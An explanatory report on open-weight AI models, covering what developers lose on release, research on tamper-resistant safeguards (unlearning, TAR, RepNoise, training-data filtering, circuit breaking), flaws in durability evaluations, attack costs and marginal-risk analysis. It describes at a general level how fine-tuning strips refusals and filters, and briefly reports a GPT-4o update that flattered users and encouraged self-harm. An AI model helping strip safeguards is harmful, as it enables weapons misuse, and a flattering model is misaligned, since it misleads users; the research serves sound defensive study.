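# Open-weight AI models: safety risks, enforcement after release, and the limits of developer self-regulation

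## What an open-weight model is and what its developer gives up

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. A closed model's weights stay on its developer's servers, so other people can only send the model requests and read its replies. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models, while the best-known models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are open-weight. The difference matters for safety because most measures developers take against misuse operate on their own servers and so don't apply to copies that people download and run elsewhere.

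A language model is a very large formula. It converts text into numbers, combines them with stored numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. Developers set the weights through training, which starts with random values. The model predicts the next fragment of a real text, and the computer compares the prediction with what actually follows, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This is repeated over trillions of fragments, and the weights come to store what the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped guide.

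Training a model produces a file of weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill 405 gigabytes at one byte each. The file is large, but people can copy it like any other.

Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a much smaller set of examples, and it costs far less than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its medical notes. Developers use the same method to teach refusals: they train the model on examples of refusing harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, until it also declines similar new requests. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security firm Mindgard, told CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that most open and closed models get some training of this kind. Because the refusals come from training, they are stored in the same weights as everything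 else the model can do. The file has no separate safeguard, and anyone who has it can train the model again.

### Degrees of openness

Most downloadable models are not open source, although journalists and companies often use the term for all of them. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it and a licence that places few restrictions on its users. Most AI developers publish the weights but not the training data or training code. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot repeat or inspect the training that produced it. Meta also restricts how people may use its Llama models, so their licence is not open source either.

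Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale with seven steps. The first four count as closed.

| Level of access | What people outside the company can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing: the company keeps the model for itself (Google's Flamingo) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website (Midjourney v7) |
| Access through an API, a channel for other software | Send requests from their own programs (Claude 4) |
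| API access with fine-tuning | Also fine-tune a version that stays on the host's servers (GPT-5) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them anywhere (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and reuse the training materials, within the licence (BLOOM) |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use |

The step from the fourth row to the fifth matters most for safety. Up to the fourth row, the developer can still refuse a particular customer. Once it takes that step, it loses control of the model. Publishing the data and code as well helps outsiders learn more about the model, but the developer has already lost control by then.

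### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose somebody wants working code to break into a hospital's unpatched server. If a company hosts the model, that person must first open an account with the company, which can limit how many requests the account sends. A filter can check each request before it reaches the model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, screens for hacking and biological weapons this way, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. If the request passes the filter, the model's training should lead it to refuse. If the model answers anyway, a second filter can check the answer and block it before the user sees it.

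Bengio and colleagues find that people who try to get around safeguards like these still succeed at a high rate. But their attempts leave a record. The host can notice a pattern across weeks of requests, investigate, close the account, and then change its filters or the model itself for every customer at once. Anthropic did roughly this in 2026, when it found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. As a last resort, a host can switch the model off.

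Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no account with the developer, so the developer can't identify them or limit their requests. The developer may publish filters with the weights, but the user decides whether to run them, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call disabling them trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The model's refusal training is part of the weights, but the user can remove it through further training or direct edits, and the model will then answer requests it used to refuse. The developer receives no log of these requests and has no account to ban. If the developer learns of an attack and publishes a safer version, the attacker can keep using the old one.

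The developer also can no longer ensure that the model's output is marked as machine-made. A host can put hidden marks into the text or images its model generates so that others can later identify them, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that somebody running a private copy can leave the marks out. This account deserves some extra weight because one of the two organisations behind it is Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases some of the strongest open-weight models and has no commercial reason to exaggerate what developers give up by doing so.

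Many people who use open-weight models never download them. *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (Anews, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock runs models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI for its customers. A cloud company that hosts a model can screen requests and close accounts much as a closed developer can, so it has some of the controls that the model's developer gave up. But these controls apply only to customers who keep using the service, and an attacker who can download the model has little reason to do so.

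The other qualification is that not everyone who can download a model has the hardware to run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between whether a model is available and who can use it. Running Llama 3.1 405B, even in its more compact 8-bit form, takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. These cost about $25,000 each when they wrote, or about $200,000 in total before the price of the servers. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Tse and colleagues infer that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a worry about well-resourced attackers. The purchase price overstates the barrier, since people can rent such chips from cloud companies, and smaller models run on a personal computer.

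### Why release runs one way

A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 17 July 2026, and within three days it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let other companies run the model on their own machines. By September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed K3 among the leading open-weight models.

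A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year, it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. People now download that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a correction and asked people to use it.

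Hugging Face could delete the model file, which Bengio and colleagues judge would put a significant barrier in the way of many casual wrongdoers. A determined one will find a copy that someone else has stored or posted elsewhere. Flaws unrelated to malice also persist in downloaded copies, because companies that build products on them inherit the flaws and get a fix only if they download it themselves.

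Developers who are unsure about a model's dangers have a reason to delay releasing its weights, because they can still release them later but cannot recall them afterward. This reason is not conclusive. Delay withholds the model's benefits from everyone who would have used it well, and closed weights are only as safe as the developer's security, since a thief who copied them would have everything a download offers. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

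One attraction of an open-weight model for users is that nobody can take it back. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A shutdown like this would not have affected a company running a model it had downloaded. A host's ability to withdraw a model completely is useful if the model is dangerous, but it is also a risk to businesses that depend on the model.

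### What openness offers

The most obvious benefit of open weights is to researchers. Looking inside a model to find out how it arrives at its answers often requires the weights, which an API does not supply. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier (the most capable models of the time). Outsiders can also test a developer's claims about its model, although they cannot check everything without the training data.

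Hospitals, banks and governments can run an open-weight model on their own premises without sending sensitive records to anyone else's server. People whom the big companies serve badly can adapt a model to their own needs. For example, speakers of a minority language can fine-tune one for their language without waiting for a company to see a market there, and a law office can fine-tune one for legal drafting.

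Users of a downloaded model usually pay only for computing, and hosts have to compete on price because any cloud company may offer the same model. The European bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure whether the engineers got as much done, but it explains why closed developers regard open models as serious competition.

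The broadest argument for open weights is that they spread power over AI. If only a handful of firms can run capable AI, those firms and the governments with authority over them decide who uses it and for what. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, considers preventing this concentration of power the clearest case for open models, according to Newsroom America. Open weights reduce these firms' control but don't end it, because other people can use and change a published model, but very few can afford to train its successor.

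Hardly anyone in the dispute denies these benefits, and the disagreement is about models at or near the frontier. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and probably the most prominent of those urging caution, writes in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that open-weight models are "a public good" so long as they lack dangerous capabilities, and that his company has never called for a ban. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping the weights of the most capable systems closed and leaving less capable models open to preserve the benefits.

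### Who releases weights, and why the dispute sharpened in 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models in late 2026 come from China, where the main developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. In the United States, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have released weights, and Amazon joined them on 1 December 2026 with Ergo. Mistral AI is the leading European developer. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best open-weight score on eight of nine public benchmarks, even though Amazon had an incentive to choose tests that favored its own model.

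In July, the release of Kimi K3, a downloadable model only months behind the best closed ones, turned a long-running technical argument into a political one. The White House accused Moonshot of building K3 by covertly training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that most of the industry then signed a letter defending open weights, while Anthropic did not. Companies on both sides have money at stake, because cheap open models take customers from companies that sell access to closed ones and increase demand for chips from Nvidia, which organised the letter.

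## Safeguards that survive modification of the model

After release, the only safeguards that reliably stay with an open-weight model are those built into its weights, which anyone who downloads them can change. Researchers have therefore been looking for tamper-resistant safeguards, which keep working after someone retrains the model. The best ones now withstand far more retraining than those of a few years ago, but an attacker with enough data and computing power can still undo any safeguard built so far.

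### Filters, refusals and missing knowledge

A developer can put filters around a model, train it to refuse harmful requests, or prevent it from learning dangerous material. Publishing the weights affects each safeguard differently.

Filters are a strong protection when the model runs on a host's servers, because users can't tamper with them and they can block requests the model would have answered. Once the weights are public, filters become the weakest of the three safeguards, since whoever runs the model can leave them out. They are still worth publishing, because an honest company building a product on the model may want to screen its customers' requests.

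Trained refusals come with every download, but they mostly change whether the model uses its knowledge and leave that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls removing this wrapper trivial, and Casper and colleagues point to thousands of published text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

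Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. When a hospital fine-tunes a model on its medical notes, for example, the training changes the same weights that store the refusals. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning for harmless purposes among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released. A company that adapts a model therefore can't assume that the developer's safety test results still apply to its version. Preventing such accidents is a more modest goal than stopping an attacker, but Qi and colleagues consider a safeguard that achieves only this goal worth having.

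Keeping dangerous knowledge out of an open model is the most promising safeguard. Removing a model's refusals restores access to abilities it already had. If the model never had an ability, an attacker has to train it to acquire one, which requires good training data. This safeguard also denies the knowledge to honest users, and it doesn't prevent the many kinds of harm, such as harassment, that require no special knowledge.

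### Unlearning and simulated attacks

The obvious way to get a model without dangerous knowledge is to leave the material out of its training data. That means training from scratch, which is very expensive, so many researchers have instead tried to remove knowledge from finished models, which they call unlearning. Typically they collect a "forget set" of dangerous text and a "retain set" of ordinary text, then train the model further so that its internal processing of the dangerous text turns into noise while its processing of the ordinary text stays the same.

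Researchers usually check the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to building weapons rather than how to build one, on the assumption that a model without the related knowledge won't know how to build a weapon either. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right.

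Unlearning seems to work until someone retrains the model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. One well-known method, RMU, cut the model's biosecurity score from 70.5% to 31.2%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 64.9% on average. RMU had evidently hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

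Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a remedy called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. It begins with ordinary unlearning and then trains the model against simulated attackers. This second stage has two levels:

- At the inner level, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to bring the dangerous knowledge back. (In one step, the computer processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.)
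- At the outer level, the defender adjusts the original weights so that the attacker's copy does worse on the dangerous material, without harming the model's ordinary abilities.

The defender repeats this 750 times with different attacks. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attacker has changed them. L_TR is small when the attacked model still performs poorly on the dangerous material. L_retain is small when the model, before any attack, predicts ordinary text well and processes it internally much as the original did. The two λs set how much each term counts. Tamirisa and colleagues gave resistance four times the weight of ordinary ability for biology and cybersecurity, and three times for chemistry.

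The first term is hard to compute because the defender needs to know how a small change in the starting weights would alter the result of 64 steps of an attacker's training. As a shortcut, Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, work out which adjustment would make the attacked copy worse at the dangerous material, and apply that adjustment to the weights from before the attack.

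The choice of L_TR also made a large difference. An earlier approach tried to maximize the attacker's prediction errors, but the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. TAR instead trains the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words. With this version, the simulated attackers eventually failed throughout their 64 steps.

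The table gives the main results as percentages of questions answered correctly. Tamirisa and colleagues averaged the scores after tampering over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. LLMU, an unlearning method from 2023, was the best of the competing methods in the main comparison. The last column shows the score on a broad test of other subjects, without TAR and with it.

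| Subject | No defence | LLMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR kept the scores close to random guessing in cases where LLMU lost most of its effect. It also lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer to accept when its users can switch to a rival model.

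The averages also make TAR look more robust than it is. In biosecurity, four of the 26 attacks brought the score back to 60% or more, not far below the undefended model's 70.5%. An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so the worst result matters more than the average. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR resists some forms of fine-tuning less well than others, and they expect that further training could close the gaps.

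TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, the TAR model still complied with more than 60% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

### How weak tests overstate durability

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues claimed less for TAR in the conference version of their paper than in the preprint. In the 2024 preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the 2025 ICLR version, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds", and most of the attacks run for 500 steps.

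In the meantime, Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google had retested TAR. They also tested Representation Noising (RepNoise), which pushes a model's internal response to harmful questions toward random noise. They used the protected models that the inventors had published, and only the kinds of attack that the inventors said these models could withstand. In the later TAR paper, TAR's inventors thank five members of the team for discussions, so the team's results probably contributed to the smaller claim.

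Qi and colleagues' simplest check was to repeat the original experiments. The RepNoise paper had reported that the protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on 10,000 harmful examples, but the code used for that test always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. In two of the settings they tried, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no protection.

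TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks on it, running each five times. TAR's inventors had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. In the repeated runs, each attack's best result was above 60%. The original results were reported honestly and fell within the range of the new ones, but each came from a single run, and a real attacker can try again with some more computing time.

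The question format also affected the results. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, as if it had forgotten everything. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any tampering. The model still had the knowledge, but the original test had failed to detect it.

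TAR's inventors had meanwhile found a fault in their training data and released a corrected model, which passed this check. But it gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. Its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied with more general harmful requests than the original model did (32.2% against 22.2% on one test), perhaps because the new training had weakened the refusals it had learned earlier. The inventors missed most of the damage because they had measured ordinary ability mainly with a multiple-choice knowledge test, where the score fell by only about ten points.

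Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. A model may therefore score well above chance by using test-taking habits, without knowing any dangerous biology. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

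Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder in some cases, but they object to broad claims about these defences. They recommend following the practice of companies that certify safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A developer could make a similarly exact claim about a model, so that a government or a customer would know what the safeguard protects against.

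Two later papers suggest that the problem is general. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of defences often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but know of no outside test in which a defence resisted more than several hundred training steps. Nearly all of this testing concerns fine-tuning, which *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues is an incomplete measure because people who run a model themselves can manipulate it in ways that take fewer resources.

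### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, who mostly work at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, took the expensive approach of training models from scratch and removing documents about dangerous biology before training. The models were identical except for their data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

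Hundreds of millions of documents are too many for people to read, so the researchers built a filter with two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. The rest go to a small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, which classifies whether each document is actually about the unwanted subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

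The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document that the word search flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. Much of the removed text must have been harmless biology, since a word search can flag textbooks as well as weapons manuals. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in the models' unrelated abilities.

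O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted this training for the full 10,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, one of the strongest existing defences, to a model trained on the unfiltered data. Circuit breaking is applied after the main training and scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as methods of this type.

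The difference was also clear without an attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles to simulate a company adapting a model to its own documents. The models protected by circuit breaking soon regained their knowledge of dangerous biology, though the articles had nothing to do with it. The filtered models did not improve at all. Fine-tuning can accidentally remove a barrier to knowledge a model already has, but it is unlikely to teach a model virology from general encyclopedia text.

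#### When the user supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put them to filtered models with and without the abstract. The models did well when they had the abstract. This is a serious limitation because many language models can now search the web for information.

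It is harder to say how much search access helps an attacker who uses a model trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can search for the right paper could also read it without the model. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that finding the right paper takes skill. They note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that a model trained on the field's literature may have the same advantage over one that wasn't. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering still hinders an attacker somewhat, even when the model has a search engine.

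Circuit breaking complements filtering. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer the biology questions even when the prompt included the abstract, and a model with both protections resisted a wider range of attacks than a model with either one. But none of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This failed, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents, though wrong, made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

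#### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering training data has worked best at keeping factual knowledge out of a model. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones, and O'Brien and colleagues found that such filtering did not consistently help against fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works on the details of a virus experiment because those details are precise and appear in relatively few documents, so a model that never sees the documents won't know them. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no precise facts, so in their view a model can learn to do either from almost any text.

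Hacking is a difficult case for the same reason. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, such as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to understand how somebody could exploit it. The relevant knowledge is spread through ordinary code, documentation and bug reports, and a developer who removed all of it would have a model that is bad at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. A developer could remove only the most explicit attack guides, but a model that is good at code might work out much of their content itself.

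Filtering can fail even in biology. Casper and colleagues report that one version did not work when researchers applied it to OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they say that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain why results differ. In other work they review, filtering for narrower scientific topics also failed to produce durable safeguards.

The *Deep Ignorance* models are also small and were never meant to compete with commercial ones. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them soon after they could answer half of the original biology questions. A model hundreds of times larger may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or infer the missing facts from related subjects. The results show that filtering can work, but nobody had published a test at that scale with enough detail to show how well it would work in frontier models.

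#### Keeping part of the model back

A developer who doubts all of these methods could publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers. Users would run the published part themselves and query those servers for the rest. The developer could then still monitor requests, but this would not be an open-weight release in the usual sense, because nobody else could run the whole model.

Casper and colleagues discuss such arrangements as a possible step toward full release and see two difficulties. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent this. The model also runs more slowly because the two parts must constantly exchange data to process each fragment of text. Developers could instead encrypt the published weights, but current methods can handle only models with tens of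 millions of weights, and the leading models have thousands of times more.

### Scoring a whole attack

Researchers usually measure durability by the number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands before the dangerous ability returns. The amount of training in a step varies, however, because researchers choose how many examples each one includes. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 10,000 steps of 16 examples, or 160,000 examples altogether. One of the attacks on TAR that Qi and colleagues repeated used 1,000 steps of 64 examples, or 64,000. The *Deep Ignorance* attack therefore had ten times as many steps but only two and a half times as many examples.

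A count of steps also leaves out what happens to the model's usefulness. A defender could make any model perfectly safe by replacing its weights with random numbers. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore combine safety and usefulness in one score, which they calculate at regular intervals during an attack:

score(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Here t is the number of fine-tuning steps so far. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average result on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Because the score is a product, a model that does very badly on either part gets a low score. The overall result is the area under the curve of these scores over the whole attack.

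An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model starts with a safety of 0.75, the value that random guessing would produce, and a capability of 0.72. Its score at step 0 is 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54. During the attack the score falls to 0.30 at step 100 and to 0.06 at step 500. If we connect these points with straight lines, the area has two parts:

- Steps 0 to 100: the average score is (0.54 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.42, and 0.42 × 100 = 42.
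- Steps 100 to 500: the average score is (0.30 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.18, and 0.18 × 400 = 72.

The total area is 114, about 42% of the 270 that a model would have if it kept its initial score of 0.54 for all 500 steps. Measuring only the first and last scores would show a fall from 0.54 to 0.06, whether the score collapsed after 50 steps or after 400.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 small models after attacks of 500 steps. Their published scores are all below 1, which suggests that they divided the area by the number of steps; the invented model would score 114 / 500 = 0.228 on that scale. The highest score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special protection against tampering. Of two closely related versions of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, the one trained with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and the one with no defence scored 0.316. Each test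 used only 100 questions, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

TAR came last with a score of 0.145, averaging 0.917 on safety and 0.144 on capability. Random guessing would have given a safety score of only 0.75, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers to most of the questions, dangerous or not. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' findings on its mathematics performance.

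The combined score also has a weakness, since it treats all loss of ability as bad. If a model breaks down when an attacker retrains it, the defence has worked, because the attacker has gained nothing. Loss of ability is harmful when it affects honest users, either because the published model is already damaged or because it breaks when they fine-tune it for their own purposes. TAR's ranking is fair with respect to damage in the published model, but the formula would underrate a future defence that damaged only hostile copies. Publishing the two separate curves alongside the combined score would solve most of the problem.

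### What tampering can be made to cost

Each safeguard described so far makes an attack take more time and money. The attack that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200 and treats this as the price of breaking the safeguard. But the safeguard survived that attack, so a successful one would cost more, by an unknown amount. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that the attack's 10,000 steps are not very many, because somebody who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

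O'Brien and colleagues expect the harder part to be finding the right text to train on. WMDP's questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they cover fairly harmless material. Someone who wanted to teach a model real weapons knowledge would need experts who could write or recognise accurate instructions, which O'Brien and colleagues think might cost tens of thousands of dollars. If they are right, filtering would be a real obstacle to a lone amateur but a minor one to a state laboratory that already employs such experts. Casper and colleagues say it remains unclear how much of a bottleneck the data would be.

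Computing also gets cheaper. The forum post uses estimates by the research organisation Epoch that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. By the post's calculation, a safeguard that must still cost at least $10,000 to break in three years would have to cost about $27,000 to break today if only chips get cheaper (1.4³ × $10,000), and more than $700,000 if algorithms also keep improving at the same rate.

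The lower figure is probably the better guide for a model that is already public, because most of the algorithmic progress makes new models cheaper to train and does less to help someone alter an old one. Even so, $27,000 is more than a hundred times what the *Deep Ignorance* models have been shown to withstand. Those models are small, and each step costs more on a large model, but large models tend to learn from fewer examples, so an attacker might need fewer steps. The post reports finding no published measurements of how resistance changes with size, so measuring this may be the most useful next experiment.

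The falling cost of training also limits how useful a safeguard can be. Once an attacker can train an equally capable model from scratch for less than the cost of breaking the safeguard, strengthening it achieves nothing. The largest language models are far from that limit, but specialised models are much closer. Scientists have used one such model, Evo 2, which was trained on DNA, to design a working virus that infects bacteria. The post estimates that Evo 2 cost about $10 million to train, and that an equivalent could cost less than $100,000 in about four years if both trends continue.

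Casper and colleagues conclude in a March 2026 review that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. In their view, defences against tampering "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". They recommend that developers filter the training data, add defences such as circuit breaking, and test before release how dangerous the model becomes after deliberate tampering. They also warn that nobody yet knows whether developers can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier, since even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

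## Marginal risk: what a release adds to existing danger

Because an attacker with enough data and computing power can undo any safeguard in a published model, many supporters of open weights rely on a different argument. They say that even a model without safeguards adds little to what wrongdoers can already do. The amount it adds is the marginal risk of the release:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

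Suppose criminals would commit 1,000 successful frauds next year if a developer kept its model private, and 1,030 if it published the weights. The absolute risk after the release is 1,030 frauds, and the marginal risk is 30. It would be wrong to blame the model for all 1,030, but the small increase doesn't make the total tolerable.

Marginal risk is the difference between the danger if a developer releases a model and the danger if the developer keeps it private. Even without the release, other developers will publish models and criminals will find other tools, so that future may differ a good deal from the world on the day before the release. Nobody can observe both futures, so every figure for marginal risk is an estimate.

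Marginal risk also differs from capability, which is what a model can do. A model that answers difficult questions about viruses may add no risk if an equally good model is already public or if attackers lack something other than knowledge. A fairly weak model can add a lot of risk if it makes some harm much easier to commit.

### Six steps for estimating it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure based on threat modelling, a method from computer security. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

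1. **Threat.** Name the harm, how somebody would cause it, and who that somebody is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different resources and use different methods.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** List what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Look for evidence that open models let people do something new, or do so much more of something old that the existing defences fail.
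5. **Ease of defence.** Judge how easily society could respond to the added risk, including by using the same models for defence.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion takes for granted, for instance about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. The first was automated search for software flaws. Attackers have long had tools for this, and defenders use the same tools to repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models this way. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably spot such misuse, since security teams routinely look for flaws. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

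The other was fake sexual images of real people. People could already make these with Photoshop, but that takes skill. Once somebody has fine-tuned an open image model to depict a particular person, anyone can produce such pictures with little effort, and people had already done so in vast numbers. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so withdrawing them isn't feasible. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and recommended acting against the fine-tuned models and the sites that spread the images.

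The low estimate for software flaws dates from February 2024 and assumes that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have become far better at hacking since then, so the estimate needs redoing. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated this assumption at the sixth step, it is clear what to recheck.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. For example, one study showed that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that experts disagreed so sharply partly because they were examining different steps.

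Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study doesn't show that the marginal risk is low. The decision to release then depends largely on who has to supply the missing evidence. If critics must prove added harm before a developer holds back, most releases will go ahead, and a mistake will be permanent. Requiring developers to prove that a release adds no harm would stop nearly all releases, because nobody can test every misuse. The paper's 25 authors include many academics, as well as employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which favour open models.

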